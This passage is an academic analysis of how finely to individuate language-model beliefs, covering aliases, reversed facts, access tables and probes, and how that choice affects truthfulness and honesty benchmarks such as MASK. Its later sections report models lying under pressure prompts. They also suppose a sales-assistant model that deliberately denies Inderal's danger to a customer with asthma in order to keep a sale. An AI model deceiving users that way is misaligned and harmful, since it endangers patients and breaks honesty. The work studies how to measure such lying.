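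Reasoning makes closure harder to measure, because a model may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had been given. So if a model answers two versions of a question differently in separate conversations, the cause may be the reasoning it happened to produce, not the wording.

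An experimenter can control for this by having the model reason once, then asking each version of the question in a separate copy of the conversation. Smolin and Wilder did this with all 16 prompts. Answers to different versions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. They usually still did so better than chance when they followed different reasoning about the same case, so some of what the models believed about a case did not depend on the reasoning they had just written.

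## Coarse-grained, fine-grained or fragmented belief

Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a strong model's decisions about a patient from a single number, however they stated the choice. No account that simple fits GPT-4's answers about Tom Cruise's family, since it could name his mother but could not name her son. An account of what language models believe has to explain both results. Coarse-grained, fine-grained and fragmented belief are three such attempts, and the six kinds of redescription test them in different ways.

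### The six cases together

| Case | What changes | Usual failure | Does the model accept the identity or equivalence? | Evidence on storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | The relation becomes its converse | Gap | Apparently, since models reverse facts in their prompts | Mostly separate for each direction |
| Aliases | The subject's name | Gap | Unclear, since Pythia-12B answered near chance | Partly shared between names |
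| Drug names | A generic name becomes a brand name | A wrong exam answer, which could be a gap or a contradiction | Yes, in larger models | No direct evidence |
| Translations | The language, and often the names | Gap | Usually in the best models tested, often not in the weakest | Partly shared between languages |
| Edited facts | The subject's name or description, or the relation | Gap, sometimes with the old answer | Probably, for many descriptions | Mostly shared with aliases, seldom with descriptions |
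| Rewordings and bets | The wording, a negation or the form of a decision | Gaps in facts, conflicts in probabilities | Yes, where the model had judged the rewordings equivalent | Untested for facts, but one number predicts most decisions |

In several of these cases, the model accepts the identity or equivalence but still fails. Only some of the failures could be Frege cases, mainly those that involve obscure aliases or weaker models working in a foreign language.

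The evidence on storage is the weakest in the table because it comes from different models and very different methods, such as counting names in training text and editing weights. "Shared" may also mean only that a model represents two names similarly, so a change to one affects the other.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

On the coarse-grained account, to believe something is to rule out possibilities. Let B be the set of possible worlds that a subject's beliefs leave open, and let P be the set of worlds in which some claim is true. The subject believes the claim if and only if

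B ⊆ P

which means that every world in B is also in P. The wording of the claim plays no part in this definition, so coarse-grained belief is closed under a change from "Pelé" to "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", provided that identity is necessary. It is also closed under translation, double negation and the switch to a converse relation.

Contingent descriptions are different. Suppose an edit has taught a model that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's brother. Let P be the worlds in which this is true, F the worlds in which Prince founded Paisley Park Records, and D the worlds in which the label's founder has Carminowe as a brother. In some of the worlds in P, somebody else founded the label, so a subject can believe P without believing D. But any world in both P and F is also in D:

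P ∩ F ⊆ D

Coarse-grained belief is closed under any description that the subject accepts as fitting, so a subject who believes something about a person under a name must also believe it under such a description. GPT-2 seems to be a counterexample, since after successful edits it often failed on descriptions that it had presumably connected with the right person.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, explain why the philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted an account with such strong consequences. For Stalnaker, believing that it is raining roughly means being in a state that, when all goes well, we are in only if it is raining and because it is. Rain cannot fall without water falling, so when all goes well we are in that state only if water is falling, and we therefore believe that too. What we believe depends on how the state depends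 on the world, and the world is the same whatever we call things.

Stalnaker explained apparent failures to believe a necessary truth as ignorance of the contingent fact that a particular sentence expresses it. This explanation works well for a model that has never connected "Jack Back" with David Guetta, because the worlds the model leaves open include some where the name belongs to an actor. It doesn't work well for Cruise and his mother, because models are not ignorant of what the words mean. They can infer that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son when their prompt says that she is his mother.

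Coarse-grained belief can also come in degrees, with a probability assigned to each set of worlds. No single assignment could produce Gemini 2.5 Pro's conflicting forecasts about Taiwan and Donbass, though some of the conflict may be random variation.

### Penny, furze and gorse

The coarse-grained account also conflicts with the way people talk about belief. Most of us would deny that Anna believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, argues that we may be wrong to do so. His main example is Penny, who learns the word "furze" from shrubs with green needles and yellow flowers, and the word "gorse" from shrubs with brown needles and no flowers. She doesn't know that these are the same kind of shrub at different times of year. We want to say that Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers but not that gorse does. Williamson's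 argument against this has three steps:

1. "Furze" and "gorse" mean the same.
2. The meaning of a sentence depends only on what its parts mean and how they fit together.
3. So "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" means the same as "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers", and if either is true, both are.

One reply is that Penny attaches a different meaning to each word. But the words in a belief report have the reporter's meaning, not the believer's. If Williamson tells you "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955", he is talking about his own birthday, not yours. Another reply is that whether someone counts as believing something sometimes depends on the guise under which they believe it. Williamson finds this ad hoc, because we normally ignore guises when we report beliefs. For example, a botanist who speaks no English can believe that gorse has yellow flowers, and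 so perhaps can an animal that eats only gorse.

If both reports about Penny are true, we need to explain why one of them seems false. It may seem false because it misleadingly suggests that she would accept the sentence "Gorse has yellow flowers". But misleading remarks don't usually seem false. "The professor is sober this morning" suggests that the professor is often drunk, but nobody who knows that this suggestion is wrong would say that the professor is not sober, whereas people do deny that Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers.

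Williamson suggests that we already use Disquotation and its converse as a rule of thumb, taking people to believe whatever they assent to and nothing else. The rule is quick and usually right. He compares it to the way our visual system judges the shapes of objects from boundaries between colours, which fails when an object is camouflaged. Because the rule depends on which sentences people assent to, it can lead us to two different judgements about one belief. Philosophers who build theories of meaning to fit every such judgement may therefore be treating errors as data.

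Williamson's argument extends to proper names if a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. In that case, Pythia-12B knows that Jack Back is a DJ, because it knows that David Guetta is a DJ and the two names refer to the same person. But anyone who used that true report to predict the model's answer about Jack Back would be wrong, since it answered "actor". The argument supports coarse-grained reports of belief but doesn't make them better at predicting the model's answers.

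Williamson himself draws finer distinctions when the aim is prediction. He suggests modelling how things look to Penny by adding impossible worlds in which furze and gorse are different plants, and removing those worlds once she learns that they are the same. We could model Pythia-12B in the same way, by adding worlds in which Jack Back is not David Guetta. Adding worlds of this kind doesn't help with Cruise and Pfeiffer, because both questions use the same name for each of them.

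### Belief under a guise

In the 1980s, the philosopher Nathan Salmon proposed an account that keeps coarse-grained reports but adds the detail needed for prediction. Salmon analyses belief in terms of a relation, BEL, with three places: one for the believer, one for the proposition and one for the guise under which the believer takes it. Then

x believes p if and only if, for some guise g, x grasps p under g and BEL(x, p, g)

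Accepting a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it, so Pythia-12B believes that Guetta is a DJ because it accepts this under the name "David Guetta". It can also fail to accept the same proposition under the name "Jack Back", and this failure predicts its wrong answer. Salmon agrees with Williamson that swapping names in a belief report doesn't affect its truth. But he attributes our reluctance to swap them to what the reports suggest, an explanation Williamson considers incomplete.

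Guises allow for contradictions as well as gaps. Pierre accepts that London is pretty under a French guise and rejects it under an English one, without being irrational. He would be irrational only if he accepted and rejected it under the same guise.

However, a model's answer under one name does help us predict its answer under another. In the pilot by Nishida and colleagues, Pythia-12B was right under the alias for 60% of the pairs it got right under the canonical name, but for only 8% of the others. If every guise had a separate entry, an answer under one name would give us no reason to expect anything under another, and for a thousand facts with five names each we would have to test all five thousand combinations.

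That difference alone doesn't rule out separate entries, since a model may learn a common fact once under each name. Edits are better evidence because they introduce a fact under one name only. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, edits usually carried over to aliases. When Oji and colleagues removed every Persian mention of a subject from training, some knowledge still seemed to transfer from English. Fully separate entries would not produce these results.

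Separate entries for the two directions of a fact, though, fit the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues quite well. A fine-grained account can accommodate both findings by specifying which guises share information. But then most of its predictions come from the pattern of sharing, and we can't work out that pattern from the idea of a guise.

It is also unclear what counts as one guise. Williamson describes Pat, who learned "furze" and "gorse" in exactly the same way and recognises both by the same features, but worries slightly that they are different plants. Only the words differ for her. Williamson objects that if a guise is just a word, we could talk about words and leave guises out. The objection matters less in experiments on language models, where the experimenter varies the words.

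Some philosophers identify guises with mental files, in which people keep their information about a thing. Williamson replies that he can't tell by introspection whether "dog" and the French "chien" belong to one file or two in his own mind. Researchers can at least measure a language model's internal activity, and they have done so for the different names of sports teams. The results so far are only suggestive.

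### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo attach the condition to the subject's access to information, not to the content of the belief. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second is useful to a hacker who has a number and wants to know whose it is.

Human memory can work like this too. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we simply say Jack believes Ogden lives there, we should expect him to answer both questions. If we say he doesn't believe it, we should expect him to answer neither.

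An access table avoids the problem by listing the information available to Jack in each situation, which Elga and Rayo call an elicitation condition. Here is a table of the same kind for GPT-4:

| Prompt | Information available | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" | Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother | GPT-4's correct answer |
| "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | Nothing relevant | GPT-4's failure to answer |
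| "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer the mother of Tom Cruise?" | Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother | A prediction from multiple-choice tests of other models |
| "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Who is Pfeiffer's son?" | Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother | A prediction from tests of GPT-3 on invented celebrities |

We can reduce these four rows to two. The information is available when the prompt mentions Cruise, and unavailable when it mentions only Pfeiffer. Elga and Rayo recommend simplifying in this way, with conditions narrow enough to capture the subject's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically.

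Tables can also represent contradictions. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks men with thin, bearded faces from line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat face with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both witnesses are confused about the beard, but only a table records what each will do. The Llama-2 model that chose Xavier Pendleton from a list as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" resembles these witnesses, since it would probably have named Uriah Hawthorne without the list.

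Elga and Rayo would say that someone believes a thing if their table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily expect of a believer. For them, having the information in some row is not enough. By this standard, GPT-4 probably believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, although it lacks some of the expected behaviour.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) describes a woman who knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of an English word ending in "mt" for a crossword. In that paper, each row contains a set of probabilities, and the row for the crossword gives a low probability to "dreamt" being a word with that spelling, though she would never deny that it is one. Similarly, we shouldn't take a low probability in GPT-4's second row to mean that it thinks Cruise is not Pfeiffer's son. A table of probabilities needs a separate entry to distinguish lacking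 a piece of information from denying it.

The fragmented account is closer to the fine-grained one than it may appear. Elga and Rayo say that propositions under modes of presentation can play the same role as access tables if suitably spelled out. But a table's conditions can include anything about the situation, such as whether the question lists options or whether the model may reason first, and it would be strange to include these in a mode of presentation of a person.

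### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He imagines Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two are parallel. Magellan never notices the conflict because he uses the first two beliefs on some occasions and the third on others. A defender of fragments would say that the beliefs are in different fragments and a belief guides Magellan only when its fragment is active.

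As far as Norby can see, calling a fragment active means only that the beliefs in it are guiding behaviour. Explaining Magellan's behaviour by saying which fragment is active then amounts to saying that he acts on a belief whenever he is acting on it. We could instead find out what triggers each belief, such as the cue "Sal" for someone trying to recall the capital of Oregon. But then we could predict Magellan's behaviour from the triggers without mentioning fragments.

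The defender could make the weaker claim that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby objects that people also act, in some circumstances, on things they merely accept. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, although I know the tooth isn't gold.

Language models also go along with false assumptions. GPT-4 complied with requests that treated acetaminophen and Tylenol as different drugs, so an access table with a row for such requests might wrongly represent it as having the information that they are different. Restricting the table to neutral questions avoids the most obvious such errors, but nothing in the theory of fragments requires that restriction.

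### Omniscience within a row

Bjerring and Tang object that fragments don't solve one of the problems that philosophers introduced them to solve. If belief is a set of worlds, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them. Stalnaker's solution was to place the premises in different fragments, so that a person can believe each one without combining them.

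Elga and Rayo's version has to allow for people who are competent at logic without being perfect. They point out that no single set of probabilities can represent such a person. Suppose someone's confidence never falls across an obvious step from one sentence to the next. If a proof goes from A₁ to Aₙ by obvious steps, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

where q is their confidence in each sentence. They must then be at least as confident of the theorem as of the axiom, however long the proof is. Elga and Rayo therefore use several sets of probabilities, each of which respects the steps that are salient in its own condition.

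Bjerring and Tang reply that the problem recurs inside each row. A possible world is complete and consistent, so if some premises and a rule of inference hold in every world that a row leaves open, everything that follows by that rule also holds in those worlds. Someone who knows two premises and a couple of rules in a single fragment must therefore know extremely complicated consequences of them in that fragment. Saying that these consequences are not salient does not seem to help, because it is hard to see why someone attending to "it is sunny", "it is windy" and the rule for joining sentences with "and" would fail to notice a slightly longer combination of the same sentences.

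Another answer is that people can know a general rule but miss particular instances of it, or that they never learn the general rule. Bjerring and Tang reply that someone who understands the sentences has no obvious reason to miss an instance, and that first-year logic students do learn general rules. A more drastic answer is to divide the mind into fragments so small that none contains even a few premises and rules together. Bjerring and Tang reject this too, because it would not guarantee even minimal rationality. A person could know that Rome is hot and that Rome has many fountains if it is hot, and still not be expected to conclude that it has many fountains.

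Language models provide simple examples of the problem. GPT-2 favoured the wrong name in the converse of a sentence about a father and son, even when its prompt contained the original sentence. If the row for that prompt is a set of worlds in which the sentence is true, the converse is also true in all of them, so GPT-2 should have got it right. A version of Llama 3 edited by Dong and colleagues also missed most questions about the consequences of an edit, even when the prompt supplied the linking fact. However, the edited fact itself may not have been available for every question.

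We could deal with GPT-2 by splitting the row, so that the sentence and its converse are in different conditions. But each such split makes the table more like a list of prompts and answers, and so more vulnerable to Norby's objection. We could instead fill the rows with sentences or other fine-grained propositions, which Elga and Rayo's approach allows, although they prefer sets of worlds. GPT-2's row could then contain the original sentence without the converse, but the table would no longer explain why better models can nearly always infer one from the other.

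### Testing a table on new answers

An experiment can test Norby's objection. A table that merely lists past answers does not predict new ones. If a table with few rows predicts answers that nobody used to build it, it describes a pattern in the model's behaviour.

In an invented example, we test a model on facts about celebrities and their parents, with 12 prompts for each fact. Six prompts mention the celebrity, and six mention only the parent. When the model gets a fact right on one prompt that mentions the celebrity, it gets 90% of the other such prompts right and a third of those that mention only the parent. We then give it one prompt that mentions a new celebrity, and it answers correctly. From this we predict its answers to the remaining 11 prompts for that fact.

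| Account | Prediction | Predictions correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One row | All 11 right | 6.5 of 11 (59%) |
| Two rows, split by whether the prompt mentions the child | 5 right and 6 wrong | 8.5 of 11 (77%) |
| Twelve rows, one for each prompt | 5 right and 6 wrong | 8.5 of 11 (77%) |

The one-row table is the coarse-grained account, which predicts the same result whatever the wording, and it does worse than the other two. The 12-row table can be filled in using the model's usual response to each prompt for other celebrities, so it does as well as the two-row table. But unlike the two-row table, which applies to any prompt, it makes no prediction about a thirteenth. A real test should therefore hold back some of the prompts as well as some of the facts.

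Norby could reply that the rule about mentioning the child already explains the model's answers, and that the word "fragment" adds nothing. For a single kind of question, he would be right. Fragments become more useful if the same few rows also predict other behaviour, such as whether the model mentions Cruise when it writes a biography of Pfeiffer, or how it bets on whether one of her children is an actor. The table would then describe what information guides the model in each condition, not just which questions it can answer.

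Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to such a test for cases described in the prompt, where a single row seems to be enough for the strongest models. None of the studies of recalled facts fitted a table in this way. Their results suggest that reversed facts would need more than one row, but don't indicate how many rows a table would need to cover aliases, translations and rewordings together.

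### Conditions on a belief-like representation

Access tables describe what a model does, but not how it works internally. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief inside the model. They ask when a pattern of activity, as read by a probe, should count as the model marking a sentence as true or false. They propose four conditions, each of which a pattern can meet to some degree.

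| Condition | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern mostly marks truths as true, on subjects where the model should know them | The pattern does no better than chance on well-known facts |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same verdict and negations get the opposite one | The verdict changes when "left of" becomes "right of" and the two things change places |
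| Uniformity | One way of reading the pattern works for all subjects | A method that works for cities fails for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern in deciding what to write | Reversing the pattern leaves the model's answers unchanged |

Coherence includes closure under converses and paraphrases, so failures of closure count against belief but don't rule it out. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from people either. They also require that the method work for combinations of sentences. For example, a probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and".

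In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probing method that had distinguished true from false sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Other researchers found that the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity. But failures like this may be due to the probe rather than the model. A probe trained on a limited set of sentences may have learned another property that coincides with truth in that set, such as being easy to confirm online.

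Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. The fragmented account drops this assumption. GPT-4's two-row table could predict its answers about Cruise very well even if no single internal pattern met the standard. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something similar when they say that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

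Other philosophers define belief by behaviour alone, so that a subject has whatever beliefs best explain and predict what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this will work for language models. A researcher can find out what people believe by paying them for winning bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's later results make this less of a worry for the strongest models, whose decisions fitted their other answers even though the bets were only for points.

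### Generalised attitudes and the sceptical option

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes widening the idea of belief to suit AI systems by using generalised propositional attitudes. Propositional attitudes, such as belief and desire, are attitudes to a proposition. The generalised kind need not be mental states, and their objects need not resemble sentences. A thermostat has one in this sense, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. A map-like representation could count too.

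This avoids the question of whether models have minds, but not how finely to divide what they believe. Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that continuously records a model's attitudes, which he calls thought logging. For the entries, he quotes a format from David Lewis that gives the subject, the degree of belief, the time, and the proposition a given sentence expresses in a given context. An entry like this about GPT-4 would mislead anyone who expected the model to name Pfeiffer's son, unless the entry also recorded the conditions in which the information is available.

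Chalmers notes that editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome works in one direction but not the other, and that models handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately. If a model's answer depends on the prompt, he suggests treating the case like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context. An access table would be a natural way to specify the context.

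In later work, including a talk called *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that models have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define belief itself, by how we can best interpret a subject's behaviour. The difference is that Chalmers stipulates this definition and does not offer it as a theory of what belief is.

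A sceptic could say that if closure fails, a language model has no beliefs to describe. Herrmann and Levinstein accept a version of this, since they think talk of belief would probably not be useful if nothing in a model met their conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for beliefs and desires. They also mention that models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether our concepts apply to them.

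Failures of closure support the sceptic only if they have no pattern. People fail too, as Anna and Jack do, and we still say that they have beliefs. If a model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Cruise and fails when it doesn't, a convenient way to predict its answers is to attribute to it a belief about Cruise that it can access only when he is mentioned. The sceptic has a better case about weak models. Of the questions OLMo 2 1B answered correctly in one language, it answered only 44% correctly in another, and we would have to know a great deal about its training to say which ones.

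### Choosing an account for a purpose

Elga and Rayo describe two attitudes to choosing an access table. A realist thinks each subject has one correct table. On the other view, a table is a scientific model, which we should judge by its usefulness. If "belief" refers to whatever state best predicts a language model's answers, the second view is more natural, and different purposes can justify different accounts.

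Someone who wants to know whether a model has retained dangerous or private information should use the coarse-grained account, or Salmon's version of it. One correct answer under any description shows that the model has the information, even if it fails under a hundred others. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model will warn a patient about Inderal, a brand of propranolol, needs an account that distinguishes what the model knows under each name, because the model may know the danger only under the name "propranolol".

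Access tables are useful for comparing systems that work differently inside. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of alien species, where two drinkers could have the same information available in the same condition despite having nothing else in common. A table could similarly compare GPT-4 with a diffusion model, or with Jack. But because a table leaves out how a system works inside, it is a poor guide to fixing it. A model that can't name Pfeiffer's son may have stored the fact once and be unable to reach it from her name, or it may need a second entry that training never created. The access table is the same in both cases, but reasoning before answering might be enough to fix the first, while the second would need new training.

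## What each reading means for truthfulness and honesty tests

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes. Tests of both depend on how finely we divide a model's beliefs, even though truthfulness isn't defined in terms of belief. A truthfulness test needs a rule for scoring facts that a model gets right under one description and wrong under another. An honesty test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, and the two statements may use different names for the same thing.

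### Four scores for one model

In the invented example that introduced the closure rate, a model got 80 of 100 facts right under description A, and 60 of those 80 right under description B. Suppose it also got five facts right only under B. It would then have 65 right under B and 85 right under at least one description.

| A fact counts if the model is right | Score | Reading of belief that supports the rule |
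|---|---|---|
| Under A | 80 | Fine-grained, for belief under A |
| Under B | 65 | Fine-grained, for belief under B |
| Under at least one | 85 | Coarse-grained |
| Under both | 60 | Fragmented, if we expect a believer to answer in both conditions |

If belief is coarse-grained, a right answer under either name shows that the model knows the fact, so it scores 85. If belief is fine-grained, the model has separate scores of 80 under name A and 65 under name B, and there is no reason to combine them. The fragmented reading leaves more room for choice, because the score depends on what we expect of a believer. If we expect a believer to answer correctly under both names, the model scores 60. If we care more about ordinary use, we could weight each name's score by how often people use that name. If 90% of users say A and 10% say B, the model will be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 65% = 78.5% of the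 time.

A model that knows nothing and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time under a given description. If its guesses are independent, it is right under both of two descriptions only 6% of the time, but under at least one of them 44% of the time, and under at least one of ten 94% of the time. The lenient rule therefore needs a correction for guessing, especially when there are many aliases.

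Calderon and colleagues use a version of each rule. They count a fact as stored if the model can produce it in either of two tasks that first quote the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model can answer all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. They take eight responses to each question and require more than half to be right, to guard against luck. When leading models answer without reasoning, far more facts count as stored than as known.

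The two rules differ most on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Wording seemed to matter much less. In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between questions that stay close to Wikipedia's text and natural rephrasings. But overall scores can stay similar while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as happened when GPT-4.1 answered reworded SimpleQA questions.

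### Asking once

Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA include one question about each fact, normally under the canonical name. The invented model would score 80 on such a benchmark. That score is accurate for questions that use canonical names, but it understates what the model has stored and overstates how often the model answers correctly when people use the other name. The benchmark can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model with 78 facts right under A and 76 right under both would rank below the first, although it would be much more useful to people who use both names.

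Some tests also measure how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance. One method takes the questions that the model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

This treats every missed question as a fact the model lacks. Under B, the invented model misses 35 facts. If it answers 28 of them wrongly and declines 7, its guessing rate is 80%. But it answered 20 of those 35 correctly under A. On the coarse-grained reading, it knows those 20, so "I don't know" would have been false, and its wrong answers about them are failures of recall. On the fine-grained reading, it lacks those 20 under B and should have declined.

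The choice of reading affects what developers should do. Training the model to decline more often would lower its guessing rate on all 35 facts, but on 20 of them the model might have answered correctly if it had first written down the more familiar name.

### Facts that a model never produces

Asking under more names will not uncover every stored fact, because a model may fail to produce some facts under any of them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had but did not express. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

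K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) ÷ (all pairs)

The scores came either from the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing an answer, or from a probe of the model's internal activity as it processed the question and answer together.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave a 76% probability to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probability of producing the answer was higher for the right one in three pairs, so K was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the right answer in five pairs. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

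Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% higher for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe scored it above every wrong answer. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and also adding the right answer to the list wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%.

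On the coarse-grained reading, the models know these facts, and even 85 could be too low for the invented model. The fragmented reading gives less reason to count these facts as known. A researcher can extract the information with a probe, but it seems to have little influence on what the model writes, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the model uses it. The probe also learned from about 2,000 training questions, so it may partly detect whether an answer is plausible. Comparing answers to the same question makes this less likely, since the model itself found many of the wrong answers plausible.

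These results also come from only one wording of each question, which Gekhman and colleagues used to save computation, although they define knowledge of a fact as the average of K over all paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may only need a different prompt. Asking the same questions in other words and under aliases would test this.

### How MASK identifies a lie

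A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken or may be lying, and truthfulness tests don't distinguish the two. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that tries to. It has 1,500 examples, each about a claim whose truth is known. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page from the company that helped to develop the benchmark, gives the example of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test has five steps:

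1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where the truth would be inconvenient.
2. In separate conversations, they ask about the claim neutrally three times. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief.
3. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter and the three answers agree, they ask two related questions. If either answer conflicts with the first three, they again record no belief.
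4. Another model reads each response and identifies its position on the claim, if it takes one.
5. If the response under pressure takes a position that differs from the belief, they count it as a lie.

Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that consistently says the zoo has mammoths, with or without pressure, is inaccurate but honest. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt states the relevant fact, so the researchers assume the model believes it and skip the neutral questions.

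The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so a model can raise its score by evading the question or by having no consistent belief to contradict. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. The last column of the table shows how much difference this makes by leaving out evasions and missing beliefs and giving lies as a share of the remaining answers.

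| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B had the highest honesty score of the models tested, but it lied in nearly half of the clear cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in about a third.

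Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 across 27 models. This is partly because larger models are more likely to have beliefs that pass the consistency checks. The correlation weakened when the researchers left out examples without a belief, and it disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

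The related questions in step 3 are a small test of closure. On the coarse-grained reading, a single neutral affirmation would show that the model has the belief. Ren and colleagues require more, which brings their rule closer to the strict one that gave the invented model 60. Their rule avoids mistaking a confused model's errors for lies, but it also misses some lies. If a model affirms a claim three times, makes a mistake on a related question, and then denies the claim under pressure, the test records no belief and therefore no lie.

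Later scores vary widely. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95%, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a rerun with seven newer models. Most fit the old trend, but two were much more honest than their training computation would predict. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), altering Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it wrote raised its honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%.

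A high honesty score on MASK may not mean that a model is bad at deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as impostors in a game that rewards deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but were about average as impostors.

### One denial under another name

In MASK, people wrote the pressure prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the claims behind them into neutral questions. The prompts and questions probably use the same names in most examples, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

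Propranolol can be dangerous for people with asthma, and Inderal is a brand of propranolol. When we ask a model neutrally whether propranolol is dangerous for people with asthma, its answer is yes. In another conversation, we tell the model it is a sales assistant for a company that makes Inderal. A customer with asthma asks whether Inderal would be dangerous for them, and its answer is no.

On the coarse-grained reading, the model lied. Inderal and propranolol are the same drug, the model believes that drug is dangerous for people with asthma, and it told the customer the opposite. But the model may never have connected the two names, and might have given the same answer without any sales instructions. In that case it made a sincere mistake and did not lie.

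Such accusations could be common. In the invented example with 100 facts, the model knew 80 under A and got 20 of those wrong under B, without any pressure. If these were yes-or-no questions, every wrong answer would be a denial, and the model would appear to lie on 25% of the 80 facts even if it never lied. Retesting it under A would give an apparent lie rate of only 5%.

On the fine-grained reading, the model's belief that propranolol is dangerous with asthma doesn't establish that it lied about Inderal, because it may not hold that belief under the name "Inderal". We have to ask neutrally about Inderal, and if the model doesn't know about the danger, its reply to the customer was not a lie. This test clears a model that is ignorant, but it can also clear one that lied. A model that can't answer the neutral question immediately may, with time to reason before replying to the customer, work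 out that Inderal is propranolol, that propranolol is dangerous with asthma, and that saying so would lose the sale.

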